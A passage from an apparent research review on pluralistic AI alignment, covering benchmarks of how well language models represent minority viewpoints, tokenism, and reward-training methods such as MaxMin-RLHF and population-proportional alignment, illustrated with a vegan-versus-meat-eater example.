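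People had also checked the original dataset. Three reviewers looked at each item in a 10% sample, and all three approved 91% of the items. When asked to add anything missing, they made a suggestion only 0.35% of the time. In another study, items for 100 situations were judged by 613 people, recruited with marginalised groups in mind. The researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups in whether people agreed with the items or noticed omissions.

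This is decent evidence that the items are sensible, but weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because readers who see seven plausible considerations may not think of an eighth, even one that matters to them. Asking people for their own views before showing them a list would be a harder test. If GPT-4 left out a view and no reviewer restored it, the model earns no coverage reward for including it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

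A consideration is also different from a viewpoint. For driving at the speed limit, the system built on ValuePrism lists efficiency, safety and a duty to follow traffic laws. Most drivers accept all three, and if they disagree, it is about how much each one matters. A response could mention every consideration on such a list without stating any minority position.

The gain was smaller when the viewpoints came from people. On 60 questions from a benchmark built on human opinions, the trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.359, compared with 0.326 for prompting, a 10% improvement. The improvement on the machine-written references was 72%, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, gained more, rising from 0.337 to 0.428.

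### Asking people whether an answer represents them

OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, uses the judgement of the people who hold each view instead of a machine's. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions. Fifteen of the questions were about political subjects such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

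For each question, participants wrote their own view and then rated how well each of eight models' responses represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). They also voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint in the benchmark. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it is at least 4.

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raised coverage to 0.69. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, the average rose only to 0.48. A model that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored lower, so they often failed to represent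 even the largest group. On gun control, seven models covered none of the six viewpoints.

Larger groups gave somewhat higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.25 between a group's size and its average rating. The pattern varied a lot by question. On gay conversion therapy, every model covered groups making up at least 82% of participants, but none covered more than five of the 13 viewpoints. On whether Russia is an ally, three models covered four of the eight viewpoints, but only 7% of participants held those four.

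Only about 60 people answered each question, so that 7% amounts to four people, one for each viewpoint. A group of one can pass the threshold by luck much more easily than a large group. Suppose half the people who hold a view would rate a response 5 and the other half would rate it 2. A large group would average 3.5 and fail, while a group of one would pass half the time. The unweighted scores may therefore make models look better at representing rare views than they are. Small groups also add noise to the correlation with size, which probably makes it look weaker than it is.

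Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the human ratings on the political questions, and checked whether its errors were larger for some groups. They found a small difference by party and none by sex or ethnicity. This breakdown measures how accurate the predictions were for each group, so it doesn't show whether demographic minorities felt less represented. The models' ranking was similar under predicted and human ratings, with a correlation of 0.88. On the automated version, Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, so these models from later in 2025 did no better than the best of the original eight.

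Wu and Bodhwani surveyed research up to October 2026 and found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four measured coverage for a population as a whole, not separately for countries or subgroups.

Automated judges pose another risk because models are poor at telling viewpoints apart. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark of arguments, reports that current models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contains. A judge that does the same could give a response credit for two views where people see one.

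### Where models fall short of people

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, apply similar measures to creative writing, where nobody can list the viewpoints in advance. They compare many separate answers from a model with many answers from people. The three tasks are thinking of new uses for an everyday object such as a rope, naming words with unrelated meanings, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

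Yang and colleagues turned every text into an embedding and drew a small neighbourhood around each human answer. A model covers a human answer if at least one of the model's answers falls within that neighbourhood. To find out what score to expect, they ran the same test on an equally large second sample of people, which covered 89% of the first sample's answers on all three tasks. Five open models averaged 35% on uses for objects, 39% on words and 47% on fan fiction.

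Both models and people covered typical human answers more often than unusual ones, but the models fell further behind people on the unusual ones. In the fan fiction, one model more often missed passages with fragmentary prose or characters from outside Harry Potter's world. The writers of these passages have unusual styles but may not have minority preferences in any other sense. Still, the result suggests that a model's ordinary variety does not extend to the rarest human answers.

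On uses for objects, sampling at a higher temperature raised coverage from 21% to 50%. It also lowered the share of the models' ideas that fell near any human idea from 97% to 92%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the ideas that didn't are arguably less useful. But only 90% of the second human sample's ideas fell near one from the first, slightly less than the models' share. An idea can be far from all of the first sample's ideas just because nobody in that sample thought of it.

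Any measure of validity that relies on a sample can count a real view as invented when a model mentions it. A random sample of 60 people, for example, has a 55% chance of including nobody with a view that 1% of the population holds. A strict validity term would protect readers from views that nobody holds, but it could also teach the model to leave out the views of the smallest minorities.

### Telling a useful viewpoint from a token one

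OP-GRPO counts a viewpoint as covered if one sentence in the response resembles the reference. A response could therefore give four paragraphs to the majority's view, end with "some people disagree on religious grounds", and still count as covering the minority's view. Research on workplace tokenism describes what can go wrong with this kind of token inclusion.

Kanter (1977), in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, studied women in the sales force of a large American company, where nearly all their colleagues were men. She called members of such a small minority tokens and described three effects on them. They attract more attention, the majority exaggerates its differences from them, and people fit them into an existing stereotype. Zimmer, in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, objects that small numbers alone don't explain these problems, because sexism would remain if the numbers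 changed. Zimmer also describes an older use of "token", for a person whom an organisation admits as "proof" that it doesn't discriminate. For example, some schools and businesses in the American South admitted a few Black people, hoping to satisfy desegregation orders.

When an answer lists a viewpoint, the people who hold it can be singled out and reduced to a stereotype, though the viewpoint itself can't suffer as an employee can. A high coverage score can also be treated as proof of fairness even when the answer is useless to them. If Zimmer is right, mentioning the viewpoint more often won't solve this on its own.

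One test is whether the people who hold a view recognise it. OvertonBench comes close to this by asking them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) show why asking them is necessary in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They asked people from 16 demographic groups to write about their own experiences and opinions, and asked outsiders to write as if they belonged to those groups, with 3,200 participants in all. They then had four models from 2023 answer in the same roles and measured which set of human texts the answers resembled more.

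The models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers. When asked what it is like to live in America, models in the role of a person with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a White person. One answer about immigration, in the role of a person with impaired vision, began by noting that the speaker couldn't "visually observe the nuances" of the border. Wang and colleagues attribute this misportrayal to the training text, where a phrase such as "a blind person" may come from someone writing about blind people as easily as from a blind author.

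They also found that the models flattened groups, giving less varied answers than the groups' members did. When playing a non-binary person, the models often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people used the same ones. Raising the temperature didn't solve this, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they varied in meaning as much as people's did.

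The models are old, and newer ones may do better. Speaking as a member of a group also differs from reporting a viewpoint. A response can explain the case for dropping meat for the animals' sake without imitating a vegan, so describing positions instead of identities avoids part of the problem. But the position can still be a caricature. A vegan may recognise the conclusion "stop serving meat" but reject the reason given for it, so a test should cover both.

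A further test is whether the response develops the minority's view as fully and accurately as the majority's. Researchers could count the reasons and factual errors for each view, and ask people who hold that view for the best argument the response left out. The two views needn't be the same length, since some take longer to explain, and a response shouldn't invent support for a view with weak evidence to make the two seem equally strong. Some models may fail this test because they can't or won't argue for certain positions. *POW* (2025), an audit of political positions, found that most of the models it covered would not or could not argue for authoritarian views, or for views that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. Most would readily argue for more extreme versions of the left-liberal positions they took by default.

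The last test is whether people can act on what they read. Suppose a response gives a full recipe for chicken in a butter sauce and adds that vegans can use tofu. Vegans may feel acknowledged, but if they follow the advice, the sauce will still contain butter. The stakes are higher with medical questions. "Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions" is accurate and recognisable, but a Jehovah's Witness who is preparing for surgery needs to know which alternatives to discuss with the surgeon, and when. Researchers could give people who hold a view only the part of the response that concerns them and see whether they can complete the task. People can feel represented by a response they can't use, and neither OvertonBench nor the tests of OP-GRPO measured whether they could use it.

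### What a brief mention can do

Even a brief mention of a minority view may be worth having. If an answer mentions that some families object to meat in schools, other readers learn that the question is contested. Sorensen and colleagues argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, which benefits the reader and perhaps society. People who hold the minority view may also gain directly. A vegan who reads that a recipe has a vegan version can ask for it, and a steerable model may then provide a proper recipe.

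For this reason, a short mention isn't always tokenism. A parent who wants a quick overview of the five views on the canteen question doesn't need an essay on each. The tests above apply most strongly when the response is meant to help the people who hold the view, and less when it is meant to inform everyone else.

The available evidence bears on this reply only indirectly. Feeling represented seems to require more than a mention. Fu and colleagues note that the original instructions for OvertonBench's automated judge often favour a response that takes the person's side over one that presents several views. They therefore changed the instructions for their own evaluation so that one clear matching viewpoint is enough. Even under the new instructions, a match that is "diluted, buried, or not central" scores 3, below the threshold of 4. A passing mention would usually fail under either version,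 but neither version covers other readers, so the scores are little evidence of a mention's value to them.

Models also need to mention a viewpoint to the readers who would learn from it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' responses with the range of claims in real online discussions and found that models cover less of that range when the prompt reveals what the user believes. A parent who writes that children obviously need meat may then get a list with fewer objections than a parent who just asks the question. If so, people who have already made up their minds get the weakest warning that the question is contested.

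Readers may not take a list of views as a sign of balance. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with higher coverage on political questions tended to strike people as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. They compared only seven models, so this could easily be chance.

Listing a view with overwhelming support beside one with almost none can also mislead readers into thinking that opinion or evidence is evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that current models struggle to do this. A direct experiment could give some readers an answer that omits a minority's view, some an answer that mentions it in one sentence and some an answer that explains it fully. It could then measure whether readers can describe the view accurately, how common they think it is and whether they ask about it. It could also include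 people who hold the view and record whether they got an answer they could use.

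## Training for group preferences directly

A developer can also put different groups' preferences directly into the training objective. A minority's gain then doesn't depend on which variations a diversity bonus happens to produce. The main methods differ in what they guarantee a minority and in how much information they require about the people who give feedback.

### Why one reward model fails the smaller group

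Suppose 80% of raters are meat-eaters and 20% are vegans. Given a choice between chicken and a vegan curry, people in both groups choose the dish that suits them nine times out of ten, so raters overall choose the chicken 74% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to all the raters then scores the chicken about 1.05 points above the curry. A model fitted to the vegans alone would score it about 2.20 points below, so the shared model ranks the dishes in the wrong order for vegans.

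Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *MaxMin-RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard procedure with a reward model.) A single reward model fitted to mixed comparisons reproduces the groups' average preference, weighted by how much feedback each group gave. The minimum error for a group grows as its share of the feedback shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. The average may also suit nobody. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader, in which DPO favours medium-length summaries that none of them strongly wants.

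Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect with two groups of raters, simulated with GPT-4, whose preferences conflicted. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group had twice as many raters, and to 42%, which is worse than chance, when it had ten times as many. Accuracy for the larger group stayed above 71% in both cases. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that, in a controlled setting without noise, learning the groups' preferences separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

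### Maximising the worst-off group's utility

MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group of raters without group labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The software then assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats. With 60 simulated raters from two equal groups, this procedure, called expectation-maximisation, sorted everyone correctly by the fourth round. It requires several choices from each rater and a record of who made them.

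The policy then maximises the utility of the group that is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, the software finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that group's score.

An early abstract of *MaxMin-RLHF* reports a gain of over 33% for minority groups with no loss for the majority. That figure matches the largest gain among the paper's three comparisons. Judged by the minority's preferences, the max-min model's answers beat the original model's 60.0% of the time, while those of a model trained with a single reward model on ten majority raters for every minority rater did so 45.1% of the time. This is a relative gain of 33%, or 15 percentage points. The relative gains in the other two comparisons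 were 22% and 23%.

The comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because the max-min model seems to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group. A single reward model trained on equal numbers reached 52.0%, which cuts the gain to 8 points. GPT-4 also served as both the raters and the judge, and the test used only 50 prompts.

In another experiment, 80% of raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard training produced long, positive reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. This is an easy case because, unlike a choice between the chicken and the curry, one review can satisfy both groups.

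The rule also compares one group's scores with another's, which Bradley-Terry scores don't support. Adding 5 to every score in the vegans' reward model would predict their choices equally well, but it would make the vegans look better off, and training would shift toward the meat-eaters' preferences. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response's reward with the rewards of its own preference group, which should cancel such a constant. To tell which group is worse off, a developer still needs a common scale, such as each group's utility as a fraction of the most it could get.

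Max-min training can also neglect everyone except the worst-off group. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives every group some weight and increases it for groups that have done badly so far. A group whose average reward has been 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. On opinion-survey questions, this improved the worst-served group's result by up to 28% compared with plain averaging. In most configurations, its overall result was also higher than the max-min rule's.

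### When the minority is small

A reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. Its expected error is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so a group with 1% of the feedback has about 4.5 times the error of a group with 20% of the same dataset. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that, under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority did roughly as well as the majority only once its share reached about 20%.

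Their alternative splits each group's reward parameters into two parts, $\theta_u=Bw_u$. The matrix $B$ describes features of responses and is the same for everyone, while $w_u$ measures how much group $u$ cares about each feature. Vegans and meat-eaters both want clear instructions, for example, so the software can use everybody's choices to learn what clear instructions look like. The table gives the minority's average score on two tasks. A policy trained on the true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

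| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the review task, sharing features helped at every minority size, and helped most when the minority made up 1% of the data. On the mathematics task, the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations and the majority wanted short ones. Sharing features helped most there when the minority made up 5% of the data, and MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin also did better on this task with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

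The review task suited the new method because both groups liked short reviews and the minority also wanted positive ones. But other people don't share a vegan's most important preference. The paper's theorem gives every group an error bound that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. This can't hold as stated, because a group's weights $w_u$ have to come from its own choices, yet a group with one comparison would get the same guarantee as a group with a million. *PAFO* (2026) shares data more simply, by training a reward model on everyone's data and then continuing on the minority's, but it also needs enough minority data to correct what the model learned from the majority.

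Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a guarantee for groups that may overlap, such as vegans and people over 60. Their policy takes a user's group memberships into account, and with enough data, no group would on average clearly prefer any fixed mix of answers to the policy's answers for that group. The error bound shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{Tp_k}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $p_k$ is the group's share of the population, so a 1% group needs a dataset about 20 times as large as a 20% group does for the same bound.

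The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees. The best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 8% more value than the learned policy did, and 28% more than a method that ignores groups. But the system needs data on each user's groups when it answers, as well as during training.

### Output in proportion to first choices

Population-proportional alignment aims to make each answer appear about as often as people rank it first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* using only $P(y_i\succ y)$, the share of people who choose answer $y_i$ over answer $y$. Their method doesn't need group labels or a record of who made which choice.

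For each answer, they find the rival that does best against it and record the share of people who still choose the answer:

$$u_i=\min_{y\neq y_i}P(y_i\succ y),\qquad \pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ would choose it over any rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed $u_i$. The policy chooses each answer with probability proportional to this upper limit. If people split 80/20 between two answers, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy chooses the answers in exactly that proportion.

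With more than two answers, pairwise choices no longer reveal how many people rank each answer first. Suppose half the population ranks curry first, pasta second and chicken third, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pair splits 50/50, and pasta is nobody's favourite. If half the population instead ranks pasta first, curry second and chicken third, and the other half has the reverse order, every pair still splits 50/50, but pasta is now the favourite of half the population. A record of which choices came from the same person could distinguish the two cases, and MaxMin-RLHF uses such a record.

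Kim and colleagues' method guarantees each group at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share. They also prove that no method using only pairwise shares can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share, where $M$ is the number of answers. With 20 answers, this limit is 10%.

Like an entropy bonus, the method also gives the minority's answer a smaller share of the output when the majority's answer can be phrased in many ways. Suppose the majority's answer has ten phrasings, and people differ at random over which they like best. Each phrasing gets a limit of 0.5, because half the population prefers some other phrasing. The minority's answer keeps its limit of 0.2, so its share of the output is $0.2/5.2$, or 3.8%, which is only slightly better than the 2.4% under an entropy bonus.

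In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share, compared with 0% under standard training. But people preferred the recommended film to a random one less often, 60% of the time compared with 78% under standard training. When Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share. For preferences about the style of an answer, it got 50%, compared with 38% under DPO.

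### What each rule promises a 20% minority

The table compares two cases, each with 80 meat-eaters and 20 vegans who don't mention their diet. Each person's favourite dish is worth 1 to them and the other group's favourite is worth 0. The second case adds a bean chilli worth 0.7 to everybody. Both cases have a reference policy that favours no dish, one phrasing for each dish and raters who make no errors. The bonus has an entropy weight of 1, the value at which Soft Preference Learning gives proportional output in the two-answer case. The max-min row ignores the KL penalty.

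| Rule | Two dishes: vegans | Two dishes: meat-eaters | With chilli: vegans | With chilli: meat-eaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training ($\beta=0.1$) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Proportional rule | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Max-min rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With two dishes, the entropy bonus and the proportional rule give the vegans the same amount, but the bonus does so only at its full weight, while the proportional rule has no weight to set. The max-min rule alternates between chicken and curry, which helps each vegan a lot but lowers the average over all 100 people to 0.50. When the chilli is available as a compromise, the max-min rule selects it every time, and the average is 0.70. The other two rules select it less than a quarter of the time because few people rank it first.

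The max-min result depends on how much people like the chilli. If it were worth 0.4 to everyone, the rule would drop it and return to alternating between the other two dishes. But each person's ranking of the three dishes would stay the same, so raters who always follow their rankings would make the same choices as before. Raters' mistakes give information about how strongly they prefer one dish to another, because people make more mistakes when two options are close.

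Brodkey and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and $b$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With unlimited comparisons, the best guarantee that covers every possible population still allows the best fixed mix to be better than the learned policy by a factor of

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{b}+1}{e^{b}-1}.$$

The factor is 1.08 at $b=1$, where people choose the best answer over the worst 73% of the time, and 2.5 at $b=5$, where they do so 99% of the time. To promise anything about a group's utility, a developer therefore needs to know how strongly people feel, which ratings could measure.

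### How real raters disagreed

Most of the experiments above used simulated groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point scale. The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were objectionable.

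Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the size of the rating.

Raters within the same group often disagreed too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within groups for toxicity. A model trained on "what women think" would therefore average over large differences among women.

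Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, so a lower score doesn't mean that a model served its group worse. Black participants might have preferred the model trained on their ratings. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask each group to judge its own model, as group-conditional utility requires.

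They also compared five ways of handling disagreement over toxicity:

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and the poor result for majority voting supports this. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average also hides who disagreed, so the benefit may come mostly from knowing how toxic people found a response overall. The last row also reflects a lack of data, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 responses, leaving only about 260. Less toxic output may be good for everyone, but it doesn't show that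 outvoted raters got answers they preferred.

### Labels, errors and the choice of target

Group methods need information that developers often lack or shouldn't collect. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires the reward model to perform about equally well for each demographic group, so developers must attach a sensitive attribute to each person's feedback. Srewa and colleagues' approach lets groups keep their raw preference data private, but someone still has to divide people into groups.

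Software can look for groups instead, but it may find the wrong ones. Fu and colleagues assign each user of emotional-support conversations to whichever of two language models better predicts that user's conversations. This could separate people by topic or writing style as easily as by what they want from a supporter. *MaxMin-RLHF* tested clustering on groups of equal size, so the test doesn't show whether the method would find five vegans among 100 raters.

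Repeated choices by the same person help to separate disagreement from error. Suppose 20% of choices favour the curry. If everyone prefers chicken but makes a mistake one time in five, only 4% of people will choose the curry twice in a row. If a fifth of the population prefers curry, about 20% will. Population-proportional alignment pools everyone's choices, so it can't use this evidence and would serve the mistaken choices in proportion too. Max-min training could do worse by treating a cluster of careless raters as the group most in need of help.

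A group may also want something harmful. If 1% of people wanted abusive answers and everyone else wanted the opposite, the max-min rule could give the 1% half of the output, while a proportional rule would give them 1%. Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under their bound, if everyone outside the group ranks its answer last, lying can't raise the answer's share above the group's share of the population. Developers could exclude harmful preferences before training, but they would have to decide whose judgement of harm to use, and the men and women in Ali and colleagues' study judged the same responses differently.

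Somebody also has to decide which population the target should reflect. If vegans are 20% of raters but 5% of users, a proportional rule could aim for either figure. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their sample underrepresents conservatives, gender minorities and older adults. Standard methods involve a similar choice, but it is harder to see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which DPO's ranking of two answers reversed when a third answer's share of the sampled responses rose from 2% to 4%, although nobody's preferences had changed. With an explicit target, like those in amortised fairness, people can at least see and dispute the choice.

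### The case for a bonus that needs no labels

A group method can only help the groups it uses. Suppose a developer applies the max-min rule to men and women to train a model that suggests meals, and 5% of each group are vegan. Both groups' reward models score chicken highest, so always suggesting chicken satisfies the rule, and the vegans never get a meal they would eat. Adding more groups helps them only if someone thinks to group people by diet. A diversity bonus doesn't depend on anyone identifying the right groups, so it could help people with a newly diagnosed allergy or an opinion that no survey has asked about.

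In *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) add an entropy bonus to a population-wide measure of quality, such as upvotes. They point out that methods that adapt to information about the user can't work without it. This is the strongest argument for a diversity bonus, and it applies to most people who open a chatbot for the first time.

The bonus can help an unidentified minority only if the model can already produce a good version of the answer those people want and the bonus is large enough to overcome that answer's lower score. With a 95/5 split, an even reference policy and an entropy weight of 0.2, the odds against the minority's answer are still about 2.5 million to one. People must also want enough of the new answers. If a bonus moves 20% of the output to rare answers and only a tenth of those suit a particular minority, its members get a suitable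 answer 2% of the time.

The number of minorities also matters. Suppose ten minorities each make up 2% of users and want different answers. Even perfectly proportional output gives each of them a suitable answer only one time in 50. A member of one of these groups has about a 10% chance of finding a suitable answer among five independent answers, and a 33% chance among 20. A diversity bonus therefore helps small minorities mainly in tools that show many answers at once.

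The two approaches can also work together. Developers could use a diversity bonus while collecting feedback, so that raters have a curry to choose. They could then look for clusters of raters whose choices differ consistently, and check each cluster on choices the software hasn't yet processed.

During the final training, the bonus could reward only answers that at least one group likes. Let $\tau_u$ be the score that counts as good enough for group $u$. An answer would qualify if

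$$\max_u\big(r_u(x,y)-\tau_u\big)\geq 0.$$

The curry would then pass if the vegans' reward model rated it highly, even if a single reward model for everyone would reject it. A garbled recipe would still fail with every group. The max-min or proportional rule could decide how often each group's answers appear. Either rule would still miss minorities that the clustering failed to find, so a developer might keep a small bonus for other answers that meet a basic standard of accuracy and safety.

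Researchers could test the combination by hiding one known minority from training. They could train one model with a diversity bonus, one with group rewards for everyone else, and one with both, and ask members of the hidden minority to judge each model's answers to their own prompts.
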